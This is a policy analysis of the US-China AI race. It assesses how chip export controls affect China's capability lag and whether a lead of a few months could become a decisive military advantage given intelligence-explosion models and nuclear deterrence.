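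Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, shows that a Chinese model can lag further behind American models in some areas than in others. It ranked third in the world for general ability in July and ninth by mid-September, after newer American releases, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of the target software in 41 attempts at writing exploits, while the best American models did so in 20.

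LiveBench's 3% is the hardest of these figures to interpret, because nobody has converted it into months and only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese. By late November, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index was much wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives 65 points for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one, after a change in method that hurt Chinese models somewhat. The article also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

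Other estimates are mostly judgments. In June, David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A 2026 CNAS report puts the lead at three to 12 months, according to a Chinese summary on the site Huxiu.

There is much less evidence about the lag before the first chip controls in October 2022, because Epoch's comparison starts in 2023. OpenAI described GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Huawei and its partners described PanGu-α, with up to 200 billion, 11 months later, though a large model can still perform poorly. Comparing the lag before and after the controls can't isolate their effect, because ChatGPT appeared the month after they did and Chinese companies then put far more money into language models. So even if the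 lag shrank from about a year to an average of seven months, that wouldn't show that the controls helped China.

### The rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the chip controls. Washington has tightened and loosened them several times.

| Date | What Washington did | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Banned sales of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100 | The A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips |
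| October 2023 | Banned the A800 and H800 | The H20, which calculates far more slowly but has fast memory, and rented chips abroad |
| December 2024 | Banned high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | The same, plus any memory they had stockpiled |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports to most of the world, but never enforced it | The same |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20, which stopped sales | Rented chips abroad |
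| July and August 2025 | Allowed the H20 again, for 15% of the revenue | The H20, though Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allowed the stronger H200, with a 25% tariff | The H200, though Beijing restricted imports |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips abroad | Small amounts of rented compute, and the H200 on paper |

For the first year the controls hardly limited training, because Chinese companies could still buy the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s. From October 2023 Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips but could rent them. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary in the National Law Review, describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing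 time to Chinese customers.

The H200 decision replaced a presumption of denial with a case-by-case review of licence applications. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: Nvidia could ship at most half as many chips to China as to American customers, a US laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

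The policy then reversed within days. On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule on "remote access", which took effect on 19 November. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping even the chips it had licences to sell, but didn't explain why.

The new BIS rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, and that chips already in a foreign data centre can come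 under the rule if the operator starts renting them to Chinese companies.

The rule has an exception for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, and outsiders may struggle to tell what a rented chip is computing. The rule may also have a weak legal basis. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, and had asked Congress for new powers over such sales.

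Washington has had chip controls for four years but did not seriously restrict rentals until November 2026. Nearly all the measured lags come from the period when the controls were leaky, so they can't show what tight controls would do.

### How many chips China gets

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, that is about 96,000 chips. Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise of CSET as saying that China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped sending them. Beijing's refusal therefore limited China's access to American chips, as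 the US controls were meant to do.

Chinese rentals were probably much larger than licensed sales to China, which were running at less than $10 billion a year. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data centre revenue next year. The forecast is an imperfect measure of Chinese rentals, since it presumably includes chips that Southeast Asian data centres would have used for other customers. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no loss of total revenue because other buyers are waiting for the chips.

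In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Criminal cases confirm that smuggling happens but give only a minimum for its scale. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or about 6,400 chips at $25,000 each.

A newer kind of evidence comes from the models themselves. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* (2026) describes a study which found that leading Chinese open-weight models contain numerical patterns typical of training on Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell to China. But the patterns can't show where the chips were, or whether the companies had smuggled or rented them. UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in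 China* relays a report that leading Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips outside the country.

China's own output is growing from a low level. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while some private analysts expected several times as many. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Huawei also had a large stock of parts from abroad. Each 910C uses two Ascend processors, and according to Gregory Allen, a Washington analyst, US officials believed that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million of these processors for Huawei through an intermediary before anyone noticed.

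Once that stock runs out, Huawei depends on China's largest chipmaker, SMIC. The Dutch company ASML can't sell SMIC its most advanced lithography machines, so SMIC makes advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times on older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips.

Memory may be a tighter limit than processors. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, make nearly all of it. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the December 2024 export ban took hold, and that China's main memory company, CXMT, might make two million in 2026. Huawei's 910C processor needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips, and CXMT's output would add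 about 250,000 in 2026.

Huawei has responded by designing its own memory. Its next chip, the Ascend 950DT, has 144 gigabytes of memory, half as much as Nvidia's new Rubin chip, and that memory moves data about a fifth as fast. The 950DT performs two quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Rubin, depending on the task. A Chinese company could partly make up for this by linking many more chips, since China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei and SMIC would then have to make many times more of them.

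### Ways around a shortage

The simplest way to cope with a shortage of compute is to use it more efficiently, and DeepSeek is the best-known example. Its December 2024 report on V3 gave a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company used 2,048 chips for about two months. It saved compute partly by doing much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers and by using only a small part of the model to process each word.

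DeepSeek's reported $5.576 million cost for V3 covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries and chip purchases. The 2,048 chips used for the run would cost about $61 million at $30,000 each, excluding the data centre. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of various types and had spent $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed those estimates. In 2025 it put the cost of turning a version of V3 into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000, excluding the cost of V3 itself.

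DeepSeek stated what its figure covered, so the figure wasn't dishonest. But people who compared it with an American company's total budget wrongly concluded that Chinese companies needed almost no compute. DeepSeek also published its methods, so an American company with ten times as many chips could use them too. Efficiency closes a compute gap only if the country with fewer chips is better at it or keeps its discoveries to itself.

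Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a company benefit from compute that another company paid for. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency also accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Several Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

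Distillation works best for abilities that the stronger model displays in public. Kimi K3's scores fit this pattern, and The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason for the model's weakness at hacking. American companies block many hacking requests in the versions they sell, so a company copying those versions would learn little about hacking. If copying were the main reason for Chinese progress, Chinese models would follow American ones at a fairly constant distance without overtaking them, which is roughly what Epoch's index shows.

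American companies have begun to defend themselves, for example by hiding the reasoning a model produces before it answers. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with such measures. Tom's Hardware expects these defences could help widen the Chinese lag to nine months.

Chinese companies can legally study and adapt open-weight models from American companies, and they learn even more from each other's. Moonshot, for instance, based the design of Kimi K2 largely on DeepSeek V3. A breakthrough in one Chinese laboratory can therefore soon be available to all of them, while OpenAI and Anthropic each have to rediscover what the other knows. Much of this sharing would continue without any American contribution.

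Theft could matter more than any of these, because stolen weights would give China an American model without the cost of training it. There is no well-documented public case of China stealing the weights of a leading American model. In the nearest proven case, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. Chip controls don't prevent theft, but they limit its benefits, since China would still need chips to run the stolen model for millions of users or to train its successor.

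### What a tenfold gap should be worth

Suppose the amount of compute used to train the best models grows fivefold each year, which is close to the trend of recent years. If American companies have ten times as much as Chinese ones, the Chinese would need

log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months,

to train a model of the same size, assuming that their compute grows equally fast. If compute alone counted, a tenfold gap would therefore be a 17-month lead. The measured lead is about seven months. By the same formula, a seven-month lead corresponds to a gap of only 2.6 times.

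Part of the difference comes from better algorithms. Epoch has estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, the best models improve as if their compute were growing fifteenfold a year. If Chinese engineers learn the new algorithms as soon as American ones do, they can match an older American model with less compute than it originally took, and a tenfold compute gap produces a lag of log 10 / log 15 years, or about 10 months. Distillation, tests that favour Chinese models and cleverer use of scarce chips could account for the remaining three months.

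Epoch's estimates for particular models suggest an even larger discrepancy. GPT-5, from August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released two weeks earlier took about 4.8 × 10²⁴. The ratio of nearly 14 would imply a lead of 19 or 20 months on compute alone. Yet the two models were less than five points apart on the index, or about four months at 14 points a year. Elon Musk's xAI used roughly 100 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for the Qwen3 model, but Grok 4 scored only two points higher. Epoch labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, so the ratios could be several times too high or too low. Even so, training compute is a poor predictor of the performance gap between two individual models.

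The same data should concern the controls' supporters. DeepSeek used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train V3 at the end of 2024, and Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking almost a year later. In that year the best Chinese scores rose by several points while training compute hardly grew. Chinese companies may have been unable to get enough chips for larger runs, as supporters would say, or they may have found that they didn't need them yet, or both.

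### The arguments about the controls

Supporters of chip controls expect the main effect to come late because chips last for years. Chinese companies that stocked up on H800s in 2023 could still train with them in 2025, but the gap would widen with each new generation of chips that American companies adopt. Epoch estimated in January 2025 that the compute behind the top Chinese language models had been growing about threefold a year, compared with fivefold elsewhere. If that continued, a tenfold gap would become 28-fold in two years, and the lead, measured by compute alone, would grow from 17 months to 25. But the slower growth began around late 2021, before the controls, so they can't be its only cause.

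Benchmarks may also miss much of the harm that chip controls do to Chinese AI companies. An AI company uses only a small part of its computing power for final training runs, and the rest goes to research and serving customers. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research in 2024, most of it on experiments and models that it never released. A Chinese company can concentrate its few chips on one impressive model and still be unable to test as many ideas or serve as many users as its American competitors. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's work on Qwen, said at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026 that serving customers took most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to the next generation. He thought a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

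Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China". These complaints are better evidence that the controls hurt than similar claims by the officials who wrote the controls, because executives want to reassure customers and investors, and admitting that their companies lack chips does not help. Executives do have a reason to complain, though, since Washington might relent.

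The new rule also provides early evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, within about a week of the rule taking effect, Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed releases for lack of chips, and Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region had spare capacity. Spare capacity would be expected if Chinese customers had been using much of it before the rule. These reports are second-hand, and Zhipu may have had other reasons for the delays.

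Critics answer that the controls encourage China to replace American technology. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes an interview in which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". DeepSeek has been moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Each such move gives Huawei revenue and experience and makes it easier for the next company to switch. Controls that hold China back today could eventually create a supplier that Washington can't control.

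This argument is strongest over ten years or more and weaker over the next few. Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before the controls, and a government that rejects H200s would probably support Huawei even if the controls ended, though the controls have made it much easier for Beijing to persuade reluctant companies. SMIC and CXMT still face equipment bans, which are harder to evade than chip bans because the machines are huge and need constant maintenance by their makers.

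### What would the gap be without controls?

Chip controls preserve an American lead if the lead would be shorter without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so any answer depends on assumptions.

American companies would have more compute even without chip controls, because they spend much more. Suppose the compute gap would be fivefold without the controls instead of tenfold. Counting only compute, the American lead would be 12 months instead of 17. If algorithms also improve threefold a year and both sides get the improvements immediately, the lead would be seven months instead of ten. On these made-up figures, the controls add three to five months. They would account for almost the whole lead if Chinese companies with free access to chips would have spent enough to nearly match American compute, and for very little of it if those companies couldn't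 have raised the money.

Without the controls, Chinese companies would have had more chips and might have put less effort into efficiency and distillation. Some of the catching up that critics cite as proof that the controls failed may therefore be a response to them. That response partly offsets the chip shortage, but it is unlikely to have left Chinese companies better off than if they could have bought the chips and hired the same engineers.

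A constant lag therefore fits several explanations. The controls may have stopped China from catching up completely. They may have done almost nothing, with American money and talent maintaining the lead. Or they may have hurt Chinese developers, while distillation hid the damage. The period after November 2026 should help distinguish these explanations because Washington has suddenly closed the rental route, although American companies are making distillation harder at the same time.

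### The rating for each claim

The claim that the United States has a lead is **solid**. American models have led Epoch's index continuously since 2023, and CAISI's private tests also rank them first. Most estimates of the lead in 2026 are between four and eight months.

The claim that the American lead depends on compute **holds with caveats**. More compute helps with every part of AI development, and executives on both sides act as if they believe this. But a gap of ten times or more in training compute has produced a much shorter lead than one would expect from compute alone, and distillation or theft could shorten it further even if China got no more chips.

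The claim that controls keep compute from China also **holds with caveats**. The controls have reduced the quantity and quality of chips Chinese companies can use, but for four years those companies could rent chips they couldn't buy. How well the claim holds now depends on whether Washington enforces the November rule and how soon China can make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Premise 2 as a whole **holds with caveats**, since chip controls can probably add some months to an American lead. The stronger claim that they can extend it to several years is **unsupported**. Critics' common claim that the controls have failed is also **unsupported**, because the gap, though narrow, might have been narrower without them.

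| Signpost | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, CAISI or UK AISI finds the best new Chinese models more than a year behind | Raises the rating, because models trained after the rental ban would be falling behind |
| A new Chinese model equals the best American ones on private tests in several fields | Lowers it sharply |
| Chinese progress slows after American companies block distillation, while China's supply of chips stays the same | Lowers the importance of compute, even though the American lead grows |
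| Huawei sells more than two million AI chips in a year with Chinese-made HBM | Lowers it, because the controls would be losing their hold on the supply |
| A court strikes down the rental rule, or Washington trades it away in talks with Beijing | Lowers it |
| Washington confirms that China has stolen the weights of a leading American model | Lowers it at once, whatever the state of the chip supply |

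## Does a small lead give a decisive advantage?

Chip controls can probably add some months to an American lead, but the race argument also needs those months to matter. According to premise 3, even a small lead is decisive, because the leader can turn it into a decisive strategic advantage. That means dominating every rival, so winning a war over Taiwan, for example, would not be enough. Advocates get from a lead to domination in three steps:

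- A lead of a few months gives the leader much more capable AI than its rival has.
- The better AI gives the leader a much stronger military.
- The stronger military can disarm the rival or force it to obey.

The leader also has limited time. If China stays six months behind, then in six months it can start developing any weapon that today's American AI makes possible. The United States would have to take all three steps before the Chinese versions were ready.

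### What a few months are worth

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task they can do. A model's time horizon is the time that a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. If the horizon of the best models doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's horizon longer than its rival's by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

Amadori and colleagues cite METR's early finding that the doubling time was seven months, and more recent estimates are closer to four.

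| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times | 256 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

If AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do, doubles every four months, an American lead of four to eight months means that American models can do tasks two to four times as long as Chinese models can. But a country whose AI does four-hour tasks isn't twice as powerful as one whose AI does two-hour tasks. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that METR's tasks are routine professional work on a computer. Even an infinite time horizon would only mean that a model never failed at work of that kind, and it might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas.

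The size of the factor also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating. Elo is logarithmic, so the odds that a program beats a given opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so "twice as capable" means little unless the speaker says what has doubled.

As long as the doubling time stays the same, so does the leader's advantage. Followers may even find it easier to advance than the leader does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward, because extra compute and data bring diminishing returns.

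Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates seem to imagine that at some level AI lets its owner defeat anyone one level below, but that may take a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. An army with today's AI might be helpless against a superintelligence but still able to resist an army whose AI was one generation better. A lead of four to eight months probably amounts to one or two generations of models. So premise 3 holds only if a small gap is enough, which nobody has shown, or if something turns a small gap into a large one.

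### Can an intelligence explosion widen the gap?

Advocates argue that a small lead could be decisive because AI will speed up its own development. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Aschenbrenner applies this to the race with China, writing that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI during a rapid intelligence explosion.

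Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and his co-authors have turned the idea into equations, which Ord summarises. They start from a standard economic model of research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of compute, and let *R* be the amount of research labour. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *R*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 because twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much when they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth gradually slows.

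Now suppose AI does all the research as well as people do. The amount of labour is then the compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so *R* = *CA*, and

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *C*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). If *λ* is larger than *β*, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one arrive sooner, even if nobody adds chips. With invented values of 0.8 for *λ* and 0.5 for *β*, each doubling speeds up progress by 23%. If the values are swapped, each doubling slows progress by 19%, and the explosion does not last. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is therefore about whether extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of research slows it.

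An older model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff makes it easier to see what an explosion would do to a lead. In his example, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on until speed becomes infinite after four years. A smooth curve through these points gives a speed of 4/(4 − *t*) after *t* years. Suppose a rival follows the same path six months behind:

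| Time since the leader started | Leader's speed compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times |
| 3.5 years | 2 times |
| 3.9 years | 6 times |
| 3.99 years | 51 times |

The lead gives almost no advantage for years and then suddenly a large one, as advocates say. But the rival's own explosion comes six months later, so unless the leader prevents it, its enormous advantage lasts only about six months, even in this extreme model.

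Ord doesn't think progress could follow such a curve to the end. His argument is about the generation time, the time AI takes to produce an improved AI that can start on the next one. However large each improvement is, growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced lithography machines could take decades. The quick kinds of improvement cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would probably run out if the slow ones didn't advance.

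Ord thinks AI progress will more likely accelerate for a while, then settle into a fast but steady pace set by the shortest achievable generation time, and finally plateau. During the steady period, a lead would again multiply the leader's advantage by a constant factor, though a much larger one. If AI capability doubled every month, a six-month lead would make the leader's AI 64 times as capable as the rival's. At the plateau, the leader would stop improving and the rival could catch up. The plateau might also fall well short of the godlike intelligence that many people expect, since AI would still need experiments, training data and hardware.

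None of this refutes premise 3. Ord himself warns that AI that improves AI would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Davidson's model could also understate what would happen, because its AI researchers only become cheaper and more numerous, while real ones might also become smarter.

Other sceptics doubt that progress will accelerate much. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that ideas get harder to find and that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. According to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), such sceptics think that advocates have not supported their premises about growth, or about what extra intelligence would achieve in practice. Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini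 have written a reply, so the theoretical dispute continues.

The most useful evidence comes from economists' attempts to measure the loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute. Better algorithms usually slow further progress directly, by using up the easy ideas, but speed it up indirectly, by producing better AI that helps with research. Progress keeps accelerating on its own only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of new improvements by more than 1%, counting both effects.

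They roughly calculate that this requires each one-point gain on Epoch's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since AI companies introduced coding agents. By this estimate, the loop isn't yet strong enough, though it has been getting stronger and could pass the threshold soon. They acknowledge that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

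The 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which outsiders have little means of checking. Cunningham and colleagues list the biggest unknowns as how fast algorithms improve inside the labs, how the labs divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Only the companies have these figures, and a company raising money or asking for protection from China gains by reporting a high speed-up. Fear of regulation could lead a company to report a low one. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with university researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. People inside and outside the industry take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but they can't settle the question without better data.

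A loop below the threshold could still help the leader. If the 9% gain per index point holds over a wider range, an eight-point lead, about what American companies recently had, would make their researchers about twice as productive as Chinese ones (1.09⁸ ≈ 2). The gap should then be growing quickly unless something offsets this advantage. Yet Chinese models have followed at a fairly constant distance, probably because many American discoveries spread through published methods and distillation. Theft could spread more.

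AI could also improve very quickly at a narrow set of skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI research from the broad ones that matter elsewhere in the economy. An AI that is very good at making AI training cheaper might be no better at designing a torpedo. Even if AI ended the labour shortage in research, a shortage of chips for experiments or of good data could remain. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce a huge lead on AI benchmarks but give the leader's military only a modest advantage.

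### From better AI to a stronger military

Advocates expect advanced AI to improve almost every weapon. Amadori and colleagues list drone swarms, biological weapons, hacking that disables an enemy's ability to retaliate, and automated factories that multiply production. They also mention "fog-of-war machines", which would make battlefield information impossible to trust.

Many of these things have to be manufactured. In *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe study how electricity changed armed forces. They conclude that a general-purpose technology changes warfare broadly but slowly, largely by making the rest of the economy more productive, and that countries with a strong industrial base in the technology gain most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum infer from this that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. They add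 that robotics has progressed comparatively slowly, so AI may not be able to build those weapons quickly.

James Fearon, a political scientist, makes a similar point in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays that RAND published. Even if AGI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, people would still have to build factories and organise production, and the armed forces would have to decide how to use the drones and train with them. Thousands of these decisions set parts of an organisation against each other, and the people involved often hide what they know or want. Intelligence helps with some of this, but persuading a navy to give up its favourite ships isn't mainly an intellectual problem. Karl Mueller, another contributor, assumes that the world's leading armed forces and economies would need more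 than a few years to integrate AGI widely.

Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would also run the factories. He imagines robots building billions of drones, and he expects militaries without superintelligence to be "hopelessly outclassed" within "a matter of years". So even on his account, an overwhelming military takes years to build, while the lead he calls decisive lasts months. Both claims can be true only if the gap keeps growing after the intelligence explosion starts, or if the leader uses some quicker weapon to hold the rival back.

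Hacking is the best candidate for a quicker weapon because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Fearon agrees that a country whose AI could find every enemy intrusion into its own networks, while disabling the enemy's communications and targeting, might gain a great deal in an ordinary war, at least for a short time. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. He thinks that if both sides had strong hacking tools, commanders would trust their own systems less and be more reluctant to start complicated operations.

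Better AI might not favour the attacker on the ground either. Fearon guesses that it would help defenders more, because it improves surveillance and aim, and attackers have to cross open ground to take territory. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but they also helped Ukraine hold up the Russian advance. An early user of advanced AI might seize some disputed territory, which would matter a great deal to the people living there, but it would still be very far from dominating China.

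### The nuclear obstacle

China also has several hundred nuclear warheads. To dominate it by force, the United States would have to destroy nearly all of them before launch, stop China from giving the order, or shoot down whatever it launched. Aschenbrenner says a superintelligent military's advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers by combining data from huge numbers of sensors, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Hackers might also prevent a launch by disabling the command system.

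Fearon thinks all of these plans would fail against a state that took reasonable precautions. An attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse at full scale. The defender can add decoys and choose routes and hiding places at random, which even a superintelligence can't predict from the information it has. He doubts that AI could even give the attacker a reliable estimate of its chance of success, because there are no real tests.

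An American strike would probably have to be almost perfect to disarm China. Suppose China has hidden 300 warheads and the strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three would survive, and the chance that none would is 5%. If missile defences stopped 90% of the warheads China then launched, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one got through. These figures are made up, and failures in a real attack would not be independent. A single mistake about Chinese decoys could leave dozens of warheads intact, while a successful attack on the command system could prevent China from launching any.

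Fearon suggests protecting the command system by separating nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes for messages that have to go by radio. He adds that a broken command system can be repaired, so an attacker would also need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the repair was finished. He thinks missile defence is even harder, because hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that no longer trusted its missiles could hide small bombs in the attacker's territory or release underwater drones near its ports. Worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

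Mutual vulnerability limits what the leader can demand as well as what it can conquer. Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, the stronger great power could overpower the weaker one, but that a contest between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer opponent. The United States has a vastly larger economy than North Korea and thousands more warheads, yet it hasn't been able to make Kim Jong Un give up his nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, even spectacular economic growth would not let the United States dictate terms to China on matters China considered vital.

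One fair objection is that many of Fearon's countermeasures take time. China couldn't build new kinds of missiles during a sudden intelligence explosion lasting only weeks, so it would have to rely on its existing forces. But the United States would have to build sensors and interceptors in the same weeks, and it would need far more of them to protect itself than China would need surviving warheads to threaten it. Speed would help the United States more if the attack were mainly through software, which again makes hacking the threat to watch.

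Another objection is that people can't judge what superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and cite a comparison with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon concedes a version of this, saying he isn't sure what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But he thinks that assuming AI could have any power that physics permits makes sensible planning impossible. He thinks the assumption would even be a reason not to race, because nobody could trust their own government with such powers.

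Neither side has evidence about superintelligence, so the dispute is partly about which side has the burden of proof. Premise 3 is that a small lead is decisive, and in a key assumptions check its advocates have to show how the leader would get past its rival's warheads. They can't show this by appealing to abilities that nobody can describe. Fearon's argument doesn't prove that deterrence would survive either, because nobody knows what those abilities would be.

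Deterrence can also weaken before anyone can defeat it. Rendall and colleagues warn that groundless fears of a first strike could make governments quicker to launch in a crisis. Fearon accepts that AI might reduce the damage a country could expect from retaliation, and that its rivals would respond by adding weapons and keeping them ready in riskier ways. This could make a nuclear war more likely without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

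### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The early nuclear era is one historical test of what a country can do with sole possession of a revolutionary weapon. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. That four-year lead was six to twelve times as long as the present American lead in AI.

The United States did not dominate the Soviet Union during those years. In 1946 Washington proposed international control of atomic energy, and Moscow refused the terms. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a signal but supplied the city by airlift. Joseph Stalin lifted the blockade after 11 months and kept control of Eastern Europe.

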